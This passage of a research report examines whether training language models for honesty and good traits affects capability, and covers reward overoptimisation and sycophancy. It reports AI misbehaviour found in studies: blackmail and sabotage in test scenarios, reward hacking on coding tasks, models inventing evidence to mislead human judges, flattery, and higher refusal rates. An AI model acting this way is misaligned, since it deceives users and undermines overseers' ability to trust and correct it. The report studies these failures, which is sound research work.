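| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 1 | 49.4 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 | 75 | 33.8 | 31.8 |

Three of the models learned to decline most unanswerable problems, and all four lost 2 to 4 points of accuracy. The biggest losses for the Qwen models were on a contest with only 40 problems, so the averages are imprecise. Flawed training data may also have contributed to the losses. The researchers used another model, o3-mini, to alter the problems, and about 13% of the alterations they checked by hand had failed, so some models may have learned to give up on problems they could have solved. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, the losses were larger, and Llama's accuracy fell from about 36% to 25%.

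The training seemed to carry over to factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 9% of the unanswerable ones before training and 99% after. Shi, Zhao and Song take this as a sign that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But they didn't report how often it declined factual questions that do have answers, so it may simply have learned to reply "I don't know" to anything that wasn't mathematics.

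### When honesty costs capability

On accuracy alone, models trained with TruthRL score 6 to 10 points lower than those trained with the two-way reward, which is an alignment tax. If each wrong answer loses a point, the same TruthRL models score 21 to 48 points higher, which is a large negative tax.

A small penalty for wrong answers is enough to reverse the result. In the least favourable row of the table, Qwen with documents gave 10.3 points fewer correct answers and 35.5 points fewer wrong ones. It therefore scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 10.3/35.5, or about 0.29, of the credit for a correct one. Under the rule Kalai and colleagues propose, that penalty suits a user who wants an answer whenever the model is at least 22% confident. A user who needs more certainty than that is better off with the model that abstains.

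The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much it harms the user. A lawyer who relies on an invented case may lose far more than a correct citation would have gained. A programmer with good tests loses only a little time on a failed attempt, and Artificial Analysis accepts that uncertain attempts are useful in coding. Kalai and colleagues still want to add confidence thresholds to SWE-bench. Their case is strongest where the tests are weak and a wrong patch could reach users unnoticed. If the tests catch nearly every error, a model that abstains gives up capability for little benefit.

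## Whether training for honesty and other good traits raises capability

RLCR and TruthRL each reward one narrow kind of honesty, and neither reliably made models more accurate than rewarding only correct answers did. In June 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI reported training a model with rewards for fifteen good traits at once. The model beat a compute-matched baseline on most alignment tests and was also better at science and programming. This is the most direct test so far of whether improving a model's alignment also makes it more capable.

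### Rewarding fifteen traits

The traits include truthfulness, fairness, planning for what could go wrong, and corrigibility, which means staying open to correction and shutdown. Jagadeesh and colleagues had a language model write conversations that each tested one trait in one of twelve domains, such as medicine, law or engineering. They steered the model towards hard cases, where neither generic help nor a flat refusal would be a good answer. Each conversation came with a rubric listing what a good response should do and what it should avoid.

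In one conversation, a warehouse director wants the status lights on 620 robots to look brighter before a VIP visit in 50 minutes. This would mean installing new firmware while most of the robots are working. The rubric rewards a plan that avoids updating the whole fleet, sets conditions for stopping, and states the remaining risk plainly.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train two models from the same starting point, with the same amount of computation. The baseline trained on OpenAI's standard data mix, and the other model trained on the same mix with 5% replaced by trait conversations.

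On new conversations about seven of the traits, the baseline scored 0.406 on average and the trait-trained model scored 0.607. This is unsurprising, since the trait-trained model had been trained on similar conversations. The results on 53 other tests, which cover deception, reward hacking, scheming, health advice and other subjects, are more informative. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and three losses were statistically significant.

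The table shows the capability results at the end of training.

| Test | Baseline (%) | Trait-trained (%) | Gain (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.7 | 2.2 to 7.1 |
| Contest mathematics (HMMT) | 66.2 | 71.0 | 4.8 | −1.1 to 10.7 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 23.4 | 30.5 | 7.1 | 4.8 to 9.4 |
| Following instructions | 16.4 | 17.6 | 1.2 | −3.5 to 5.9 |

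The gains in science and software engineering are statistically significant, but the gains on the other two tests could be due to chance. The trait conversations replaced ordinary data, so the baseline had about 5% more ordinary training and still did no better on any of the four tests. On these tests, the result meets the standard for strict complementarity, which requires only that capability doesn't fall. It is a stronger claim that rewarding good behaviour caused the gains.

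### What the controls rule out

The trait-trained model differed from the baseline in both its training conversations and the behaviour it was rewarded for. To separate these effects, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for generic helpfulness and following instructions. This model showed no significant gain over the baseline on ten representative alignment and health tests, while the trait-trained model gained significantly on seven, so the improvement in alignment came from the reward.

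They also trained one model only on trait conversations about health, and another on trait conversations from every domain except health and science. The health-only model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding tasks designed to elicit cheating, it scored 0.400 for not cheating, against 0.136 for the baseline. The model trained without health or science data still improved on health tests. So the training seems to change something more general than the model's habits in one subject.

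| Data replacing 5% of the standard mix | Reward | Alignment and health tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve domains | Good traits | Better on 44 of 53 | Higher on all four |
| All twelve domains | Generic helpfulness | No significant gain on any of 10 | Not reported |
| Health only | Good traits | Better on 17 of 19 outside health | Not reported |
| No health or science | Good traits | Better on health tests | Not reported |

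The main gap in the evidence is in the last column. The helpfulness control shows that the reward improved alignment, but without the control's capability scores, it is unclear whether the reward also improved programming, since the conversations alone might have done so.

### Other explanations for the capability gain

Chance could explain more of the gains than the confidence intervals suggest, because the intervals cover variation between samples on a test but not between training runs. Two runs on identical data end with different scores, since each model learns from whatever answers it happens to produce, and Jagadeesh and colleagues report no repeat runs. If, for illustration, SWE-Bench Pro scores varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, two such runs would differ by at least 7.1 points about 9% of the time. The rise in all four scores is only weak evidence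 against chance, because one lucky run could raise all of them.

Another possible explanation is that several of the traits are close to plain competence. "Dense usefulness" means fitting a lot of practical value into a short answer. "Bounded initiative" means moving an ambiguous task forward in steps that someone can review and undo, and "controlled exploration" means generating distinct options and then settling on one. A model that learns these habits should become more capable, whether or not it becomes more honest.

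The domains also overlap with the capability tests. The mathematics conversations involve proofs and checking, the engineering ones involve debugging and diagnosing faults, and others are about scientific research. This practice makes up only 5% of the data, so it seems unlikely to account for the whole gain. Capability scores for the health-only model, which had no extra practice in mathematics or engineering, would help show how much the practice contributed.

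The model may have gotten better at coding because it cheated less, though the experiment did not test this. A model that games the tests in its coding tasks gets the reward without learning to solve the problem. If it games them less, more of its reward has to come from writing working code, so it may learn more from the same number of tasks.

In one published example, a user wants to improve a program that detects abusive comments, and the tests check only whether it reports a high accuracy score. The baseline model proposes making the program return a fixed high score without training anything. The trait-trained model proposes inspecting the data and training a real classifier, which requires machine learning skill that the baseline's answer does not.

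The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed. On impossible coding tasks where neither model refused, the baseline scored 0.145 for not cheating and the trait-trained model scored 0.364. But in a separate analysis of such tasks, the trait-trained model misbehaved almost as often as the baseline (47.3% of attempts versus 49.7%). The hypothesis also can't directly explain the gain on GPQA, because a science question has no test program to game. OpenAI could check the hypothesis by counting how often each model gamed its tasks during training and comparing the models' progress on tasks that neither gamed.

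### More refusals

The trait-trained model also refused more often. Refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat and from 0.7% to 8.5% on one set of medical questions. Some of these refusals may be appropriate, but a user who needed an answer would experience the others as a loss of capability, and none of the four capability scores measures that loss.

Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% across all the alignment tests. To check whether the model behaved better or just did less, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models on cases where neither refused. The trait-trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.110.

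The gain averaged 0.20 on the seven tests that use the same kind of conversation as the training data, but 0.06 on the other 13. Among cases that neither model refused, scores barely changed on tests of scheming (0.549 to 0.551) and of deception in the model's written reasoning (0.613 to 0.610). Much of the improvement on those two tests may therefore come from the model refusing to take part.

The trait-trained model was more cautious, but it still followed helpful instructions and resisted harmful ones better than the baseline did. When the researchers put a prompt encouraging careful medical answers before health questions, both models' average scores rose by about 0.09. A prompt encouraging bad medical advice cut the baseline's score from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's score fell only from 0.455 to 0.336.

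A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. Sixteen of the 53 tests draw on real traffic from OpenAI's users, which should be harder to recognise. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of those 16. Its average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 on the other 37. The gain on real traffic may be smaller because the model behaves better when a situation looks artificial, or because the baseline had less room to improve on those tests. In either case, 3.6 points is probably the better estimate of the improvement users would notice.

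### Is alignment one property?

The experiment rewarded fifteen traits together, so it can't show which of them raised capability, if any did. This matters because the evidence suggests that alignment is not a single property that any good test would measure. Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 tests, the average correlation between alignment tests was 0.107, and it fell to 0.063 when Jagadeesh and colleagues removed the part of each score related to capability. Models' scores were not strongly correlated even between EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, which both measure reward hacking.

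The tests do have something in common. For each test, the researchers calculated the main common factor in all the others and used it to predict how the models would rank on that test. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.288, or 0.165 after the adjustment for capability. Both figures are well above chance but too low for one test to replace another.

These weak correlations are consistent with an intervention that improved results on 44 of 53 tests. They come from comparing finished models that differ in size, purpose and training, and each difference may help on some tests and hurt on others. Properties that vary independently across such models can still improve together when one kind of training rewards many of them. Properties can also worsen together, as researchers have seen when a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks starts to misbehave elsewhere.

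This experiment therefore doesn't establish that alignment in general raises capability. Fewer fabricated citations, more refusals and greater openness to shutdown all count as better alignment, and each could affect capability differently. A developer who rewarded only corrigibility would have little reason to expect a 7-point gain in software engineering.

### Teaching good behaviour before post-training

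*Alignment Pretraining* tests a method used much earlier in development. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. In one version, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well. These included invented news stories, research papers and fiction.

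To measure the effect, each model was given descriptions of situations and chose between an aligned action and a misaligned one. For example, an AI designing its successor could make the new model loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The added documents cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On questions with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. After both models went through the same post-training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rate was 34% without the added documents and 9% with them.

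The next table gives capability scores after post-training, in percent. The average covers seven tests, including three that the table leaves out.

| Where the documents were added | Broad exam (MMLU) | Easy science (ARC Easy) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Physical common sense (PIQA) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 49 |
| Throughout training | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
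| Only in the later, higher-quality text | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 47 |
| Only in a short extra stage at the end | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 47 |

Here alignment came with an average capability loss of 2 to 4 points, which the researchers describe as minimal. That is modest beside such a large change in behaviour, but some individual losses were larger, such as 11 points on ARC Easy and PIQA when the documents appeared throughout training. Adding the documents late reduced the average loss but lowered the MMLU score by 6 points.

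Something other than the good behaviour may have caused the loss. Other researchers had already tuned the web text to produce high scores on several of these benchmarks, so adding almost any other text might lower those scores. The team had the budget for only one run of each kind, so they don't know how much the scores vary by chance. Training a model with an equal amount of synthetic text on a neutral subject would show whether the documents' content matters. The models are also small and had no reinforcement learning, so they are a poor guide to whether the effect in OpenAI's experiment is positive or negative.

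### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe methods that Anthropic has used on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

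Conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice worked even better, although the AI itself faces no temptation in them. Training on 3 million tokens of this data cut the misalignment rate to about 1%, while examples of the AI resisting temptation took 85 million tokens to reach the same rate. The advice data also improved behaviour more on a broader automated assessment, which suggests that the model learned something more general than how to pass one test. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to follow Anthropic's written values more closely. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

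Kutasov and colleagues report no capability scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether teaching the reasons for good behaviour makes a model more or less capable. Anthropic kept using the methods, which is weak evidence that they don't reduce capability much, since a company selling coding agents would notice a large drop, but it isn't evidence that they increase capability. Later Claude models are more capable than Sonnet 4, but Anthropic changed far more than their ethical training.

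The result does suggest why capability might improve in some cases, since an answer that weighs options and explains a choice demonstrates careful reasoning as well as good values. But if training on such answers improved a model's planning, equally careful answers about an ethically neutral subject, such as choosing a supplier, might improve it too, so an experiment on capability would need to include them.

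### Keeping the honesty reward separate

In confession training, a model writes a separate report on its own answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains that the report's honesty score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model has no incentive to give a worse answer in order to write a better confession. Ma and colleagues separated the rewards for accuracy and confidence for a similar reason.

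Barak and colleagues use a numerical example to argue that a model should do better by confessing honestly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so faking is the better strategy. The model must then write a confession. If the judge of confessions is just as easy to fool, denying the fake also works half the time. But the model can instead point to the trick it used, and if the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than lying.

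OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Most of these failures seem to have been honest mistakes, in which the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its error. The method's value therefore depends partly on how capable the model is.

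Rewarding confessions separately from answers doesn't guarantee that the answers stay as good, because the same weights produce both. OpenAI compared the model with one trained in the same way without confessions, but its announcement gives no capability scores for either. Confessions probably had almost no effect on the answers, but the experiment was too small to show what would happen if a developer added them to all of a model's reinforcement learning, as Barak and colleagues hope to do.

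### Warmth as a counterexample

Some traits that developers want in a model make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten to sound warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

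Errors rose in all five models, by an average of 7.4 percentage points across questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The rise was 11 points when the user also stated a false belief, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

Standard capability tests mostly did not detect the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The models seem to have kept their knowledge but become less likely to contradict people. The capability tests in OpenAI's experiment could miss a similar problem, because they are also mostly exams and technical tasks. But OpenAI tested factual accuracy and sycophancy separately, and the trait-trained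 model improved on a standard sycophancy test.

There is some dispute about whether warmth causes the loss of accuracy. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) argues that training on a new set of conversations may itself reduce accuracy, whatever their tone, and adds a control that uses the same data without the warm rewriting. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a control, training three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so the conversations alone are unlikely to have caused the loss. But a cold style might improve accuracy by encouraging direct corrections, which could hide some of the harm caused by the data, so training on the unaltered replies is the cleaner comparison.

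The result rules out the broad claim that training a model to have appealing traits makes it more capable, though warmth is different from honesty and few people would call a model aligned merely because it is friendly. OpenAI's experiment may have turned out differently because its rubrics rewarded truthfulness directly, whereas the warm models learned to imitate a style and nothing in their training penalised a kind but false answer.

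### A replication that could settle the question

Researchers could test whether OpenAI's capability gain is real and general by repeating the experiment with more kinds of training and giving every model the same capability tests. All the models would start from the same point and use the same amount of computation, and the data for each kind of training would replace 5% of the ordinary data.

| Conversations | Reward | What a capability gain over ordinary data would suggest |
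|---|---|---|
| All twelve domains | All fifteen traits | The original result was not a lucky run |
| All twelve domains | Generic helpfulness | The conversations help, whatever the reward |
| All twelve domains | Truthfulness and corrigibility only | These two traits improve capability by themselves |
| All twelve domains | Only traits about doing tasks well | Rewarding competence is enough |
| Health only | All fifteen traits | Practice in mathematics and engineering is not the cause |

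Each row needs several runs. If scores vary by 3 points between identical runs, as in the earlier example, a 7-point difference between the averages of five runs each would arise by chance far less than 1% of the time. The researchers should also count how often each model games its coding tasks during training. If the models that game their tasks least improve most, and the gain disappears when the tasks can't be gamed, reduced reward hacking would be the likely cause.

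The tests should include long agent tasks, harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, and factual questions from users who are upset or mistaken. At least one other developer should run the experiment on its own models, because all the evidence for the gain so far comes from OpenAI. If models rewarded only for truthfulness and corrigibility improved in several model families, that would be good evidence that alignment itself raises capability. If only the models rewarded for doing tasks well improved, OpenAI would have found a better way to train for competence, with better alignment as a separate benefit.

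## What happens when human approval is optimised hard

OpenAI's trait experiment does not show whether the gains would survive much harder training. Researchers know more about heavy optimisation when the reward is human approval. The early RLHF experiments made models more popular with raters, often with little drop in their test scores. As optimisation continues, though, the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off and then falls.

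### Why a good proxy fails under pressure

Some of a reward model's errors are random, so a developer who keeps the highest-scoring of many answers is partly selecting for scores that are too high by chance. Under simple assumptions about these errors, the answers still improve, but by less than their scores suggest.

Quality can fall when optimisation leads to answers unlike any the reward model learned from. Suppose longer answers in the training data were usually better because they contained more information. The reward model learns to favour length, which works well for answers of a few paragraphs. But a model trained hard against it may write ten pages where one sentence would do, and its score will still go up. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) attribute the eventual fall in quality mainly to such unfamiliar answers.

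To study this, researchers measure how far a model has moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Shenfeld and colleagues also used to explain forgetting. If π₀ is the original model and π is the trained one, then for a prompt x:

KL = average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], over answers y from the trained model

The KL divergence of the trained model from the original is 0 if the two behave identically. If the original model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question half the time and the trained model does so 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

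A developer can also optimise without training, by sampling n answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. This is called best-of-n, and its KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n.

### The overoptimisation laws

Gao and colleagues found that true quality follows a simple curve for each method. If d is the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: quality = d(a − b d)

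reinforcement learning: quality = d(a − b log d)

Quality here means improvement over the original model. Roughly, a measures the initial gain and b how strongly overoptimisation erodes it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The table shows the best-of-n law with the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Answers sampled per prompt | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
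| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = a/(2b), which is 2 here, but the reward model's score keeps rising. By d = 3 quality has fallen by a quarter, and at d = 4 the chosen answer is no better than one picked at random.

Under reinforcement learning, the peak would be at a d of about 20 with the same values of a and b. In practice these values differ between the methods, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve a model and to overoptimise it. A safe divergence for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

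Having people rate answers at every stage would have been too expensive, so the experiment used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The best-of-n law, which they worked out from runs with up to 1,000 samples, also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

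Larger proxy reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The reinforcement learning law also seems to apply to preference training that has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the law fitted the win rates of models trained this way, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation.

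More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data lets a developer go. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence a developer allows, they prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the original model brings no reliable gain. Because this limit is logarithmic, ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on M fitted well. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. The tests used neither human ratings nor actual reinforcement learning.

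### When people are the judges

Because the gold reward model is correct by definition, these experiments leave out mistakes in human judgement. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied those mistakes directly. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct.

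For the story questions, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one built from judgements on this task and one from general chat preferences. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check code with a few simple tests. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the story answers, with three minutes per question, and 10 programming students judged the code, with ten minutes per program.

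After RLHF, human judges approved of more outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The table shows how often the judges were wrong overall and how often they accepted an incorrect output.

| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate before (%) | After | Wrong outputs accepted before (%) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
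| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The story model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programs had become harder to read and better at passing the judges' own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the outputs became more accurate and misled people much less often.

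However, the story experiment had serious flaws. For their ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the experiment's code. They found that it had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models never saw the stories. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not distinguish true arguments from merely plausible ones.

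Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using the full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they gave the new model the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text. They did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

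*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that training software commonly cuts off text. They withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

The original result is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF but useful evidence about tasks that graders can't check. If neither the model nor the grader can find the right answer, the model can earn more reward only by persuading the grader. The rerun supports complementarity, because approval and accuracy rose together once the grader could see the evidence.

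### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

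OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes its model's sycophancy to several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and released the update because of the positive user data. Users' approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release, so that decision was unlikely to correct errors in the training.

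This is a real case of approval and honesty diverging in a popular product. It is weaker evidence for the overoptimisation laws, because OpenAI changed the reward rather than simply training harder on the same one. OpenAI's explanation is also an early assessment, and no published experiment separates the effects of the changes.

### How much sycophancy comes from optimisation?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a small preference for agreement can grow. In its idealised model of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the optimisation pressure, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief and the original model agrees 20% of the time. If agreeing answers get a reward of 1 and corrections get 0, the trained model agrees about 40% of the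 time at β = 1 and 83% at β = 3.

Stronger optimisation can also reverse the effect of training on sycophancy. Answers that correct the user may earn higher rewards on average than flattering ones, so mild training reduces sycophancy. But if a few flattering answers earn exceptionally high rewards, they dominate under strong optimisation, and sycophancy rises. A test after mild training would miss the rise.

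Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers to prompts in which the user was wrong. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected them. Stronger optimisation with best-of-n sampling made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

Other recent work suggests that most sycophancy begins before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons (by an average of 4.2 percentage points), lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. On average, the models were already about as sycophantic after imitation training as at the end of training.

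The answer also depends on the kind of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that every pretrained model they tested already shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The tendency to give up a stated answer when the user objects came mostly from post-training. Pretrained models largely kept their answers when a user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and every post-trained model gave in more often than its pretrained version.

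These results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory. An average can stay flat while sycophancy rises on some prompts and falls on others, and the open models had ordinary amounts of preference training, so we can't infer from them what much heavier optimisation would do. The results do suggest that fixing the reward model alone would leave much of the problem in place.

Sycophancy has persisted in newer models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more reasons for their view than against it. Among models released since 2024, the paper found only a small upward trend, which could be due to chance.

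### Defences and their costs

The easiest defence is to stop training early. The developer gives up any further improvement, and needs a more trustworthy measure of quality than the reward to decide when to stop.

Many developers instead use a KL penalty, like the drift penalty in InstructGPT's training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, because true quality depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a last resort, because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without fixing the reward. A strong penalty can also block useful learning, and some recent reasoning training, which uses rule-based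 rewards, omits the penalty.

A looser version of the penalty periodically resets its reference point to the current model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that this worked better than either a fixed penalty or one that weakened on a schedule. But after several resets, the penalty no longer limits the model's total distance from the original.

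Collecting fresh ratings during training improves the reward, because people then judge the kinds of answers the model has started to give. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b d log k to true quality. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 4, four rounds would raise quality from about 2.6 to 4. Each round requires more human labour, and new ratings will not remove a bias that the raters share.

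Using several reward models helps when their errors differ. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) explains the case for giving an answer less reward when the reward is uncertain. For example, a developer might train five reward models and use the lowest score. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), such cautious scoring can substantially reduce overoptimisation, but it does not remove errors that all the reward models share. Reward models that are pretrained separately work better than those that differ only in their final training, but they cost much more to make. Cautious scoring may also penalise good but unusual answers.

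A developer who knows which flaw to expect can penalise it directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the earlier example, where agreeing earns one extra point, the penalty is one point. To apply it, the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a model trained hard against an imperfect detector may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test whether the penalty preserves the other benefits of RLHF.

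### Finding where the gains end

Honesty and capability can rise along with approval as optimisation increases, but only up to a point. The rerun of the story experiment suggests that this point comes later when graders can check what they are rating. It may also come sooner for one property than for another, so a model could start to flatter its users while its coding is still improving.

A developer can find the end of the range by saving copies of the model throughout training and testing each one with measures that are not part of the reward. Experts with enough time and full access to the evidence should judge a sample of answers, because hurried raters might approve of the errors that training has encouraged. The developer should report results separately for prompts where the user is mistaken, since an average over all prompts could hide growing sycophancy. The range ends at the first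 copy after which honesty or correctness reliably falls while the reward keeps rising.

Best-of-n sampling lets a developer preview the effects of optimisation before training begins, using less compute. Under its law, quality divided by d equals a − b d, so measurements of this ratio at low pressure should fall on a straight line. In the illustrative example, the ratio is 0.875 at d = 0.5 and 0.75 at d = 1, and these two values are enough to predict a peak in quality at d = 2. Real measurements are noisy, so a developer would need more points and should check the prediction near the peak.

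The predicted d does not carry over to reinforcement learning, but the reward score at the peak is a rough guide. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when they compare true quality with the reward model's score rather than with KL divergence. Reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak in their experiment, so the best-of-n score is better used as a signal to start careful testing than as a fixed stopping point.

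## What happens when automatic checks are optimised hard

A model trained on human approval can learn to flatter its raters, but flattery doesn't work on a program that checks whether an answer equals 408. Even so, developers can safely train as hard as they like against such programs, as in RLVR, only if the check covers everything they want, and few checks do.

Software tests are the clearest case. A failed test proves that a program has a bug, but a program that passes every test may still have bugs. If a developer rewards a model for declaring a program correct whenever the tests pass, the model is also rewarded for declaring buggy programs correct when the tests miss the bugs. Automatic checks are incomplete even for mathematical proofs. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement. But *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta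 and Joshi, 2026) points out that Lean can't confirm that the statement expresses the problem somebody meant to solve.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers and their errors. Mathematics checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form. Four setups of widely used checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the reference. Tests for code tend to err by accepting wrong solutions. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a persistent attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests.

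Random errors do less damage than these figures suggest. If a checker accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones, a right answer earns 1 − m on average and a wrong one earns f. The difference is:

J = 1 − f − m

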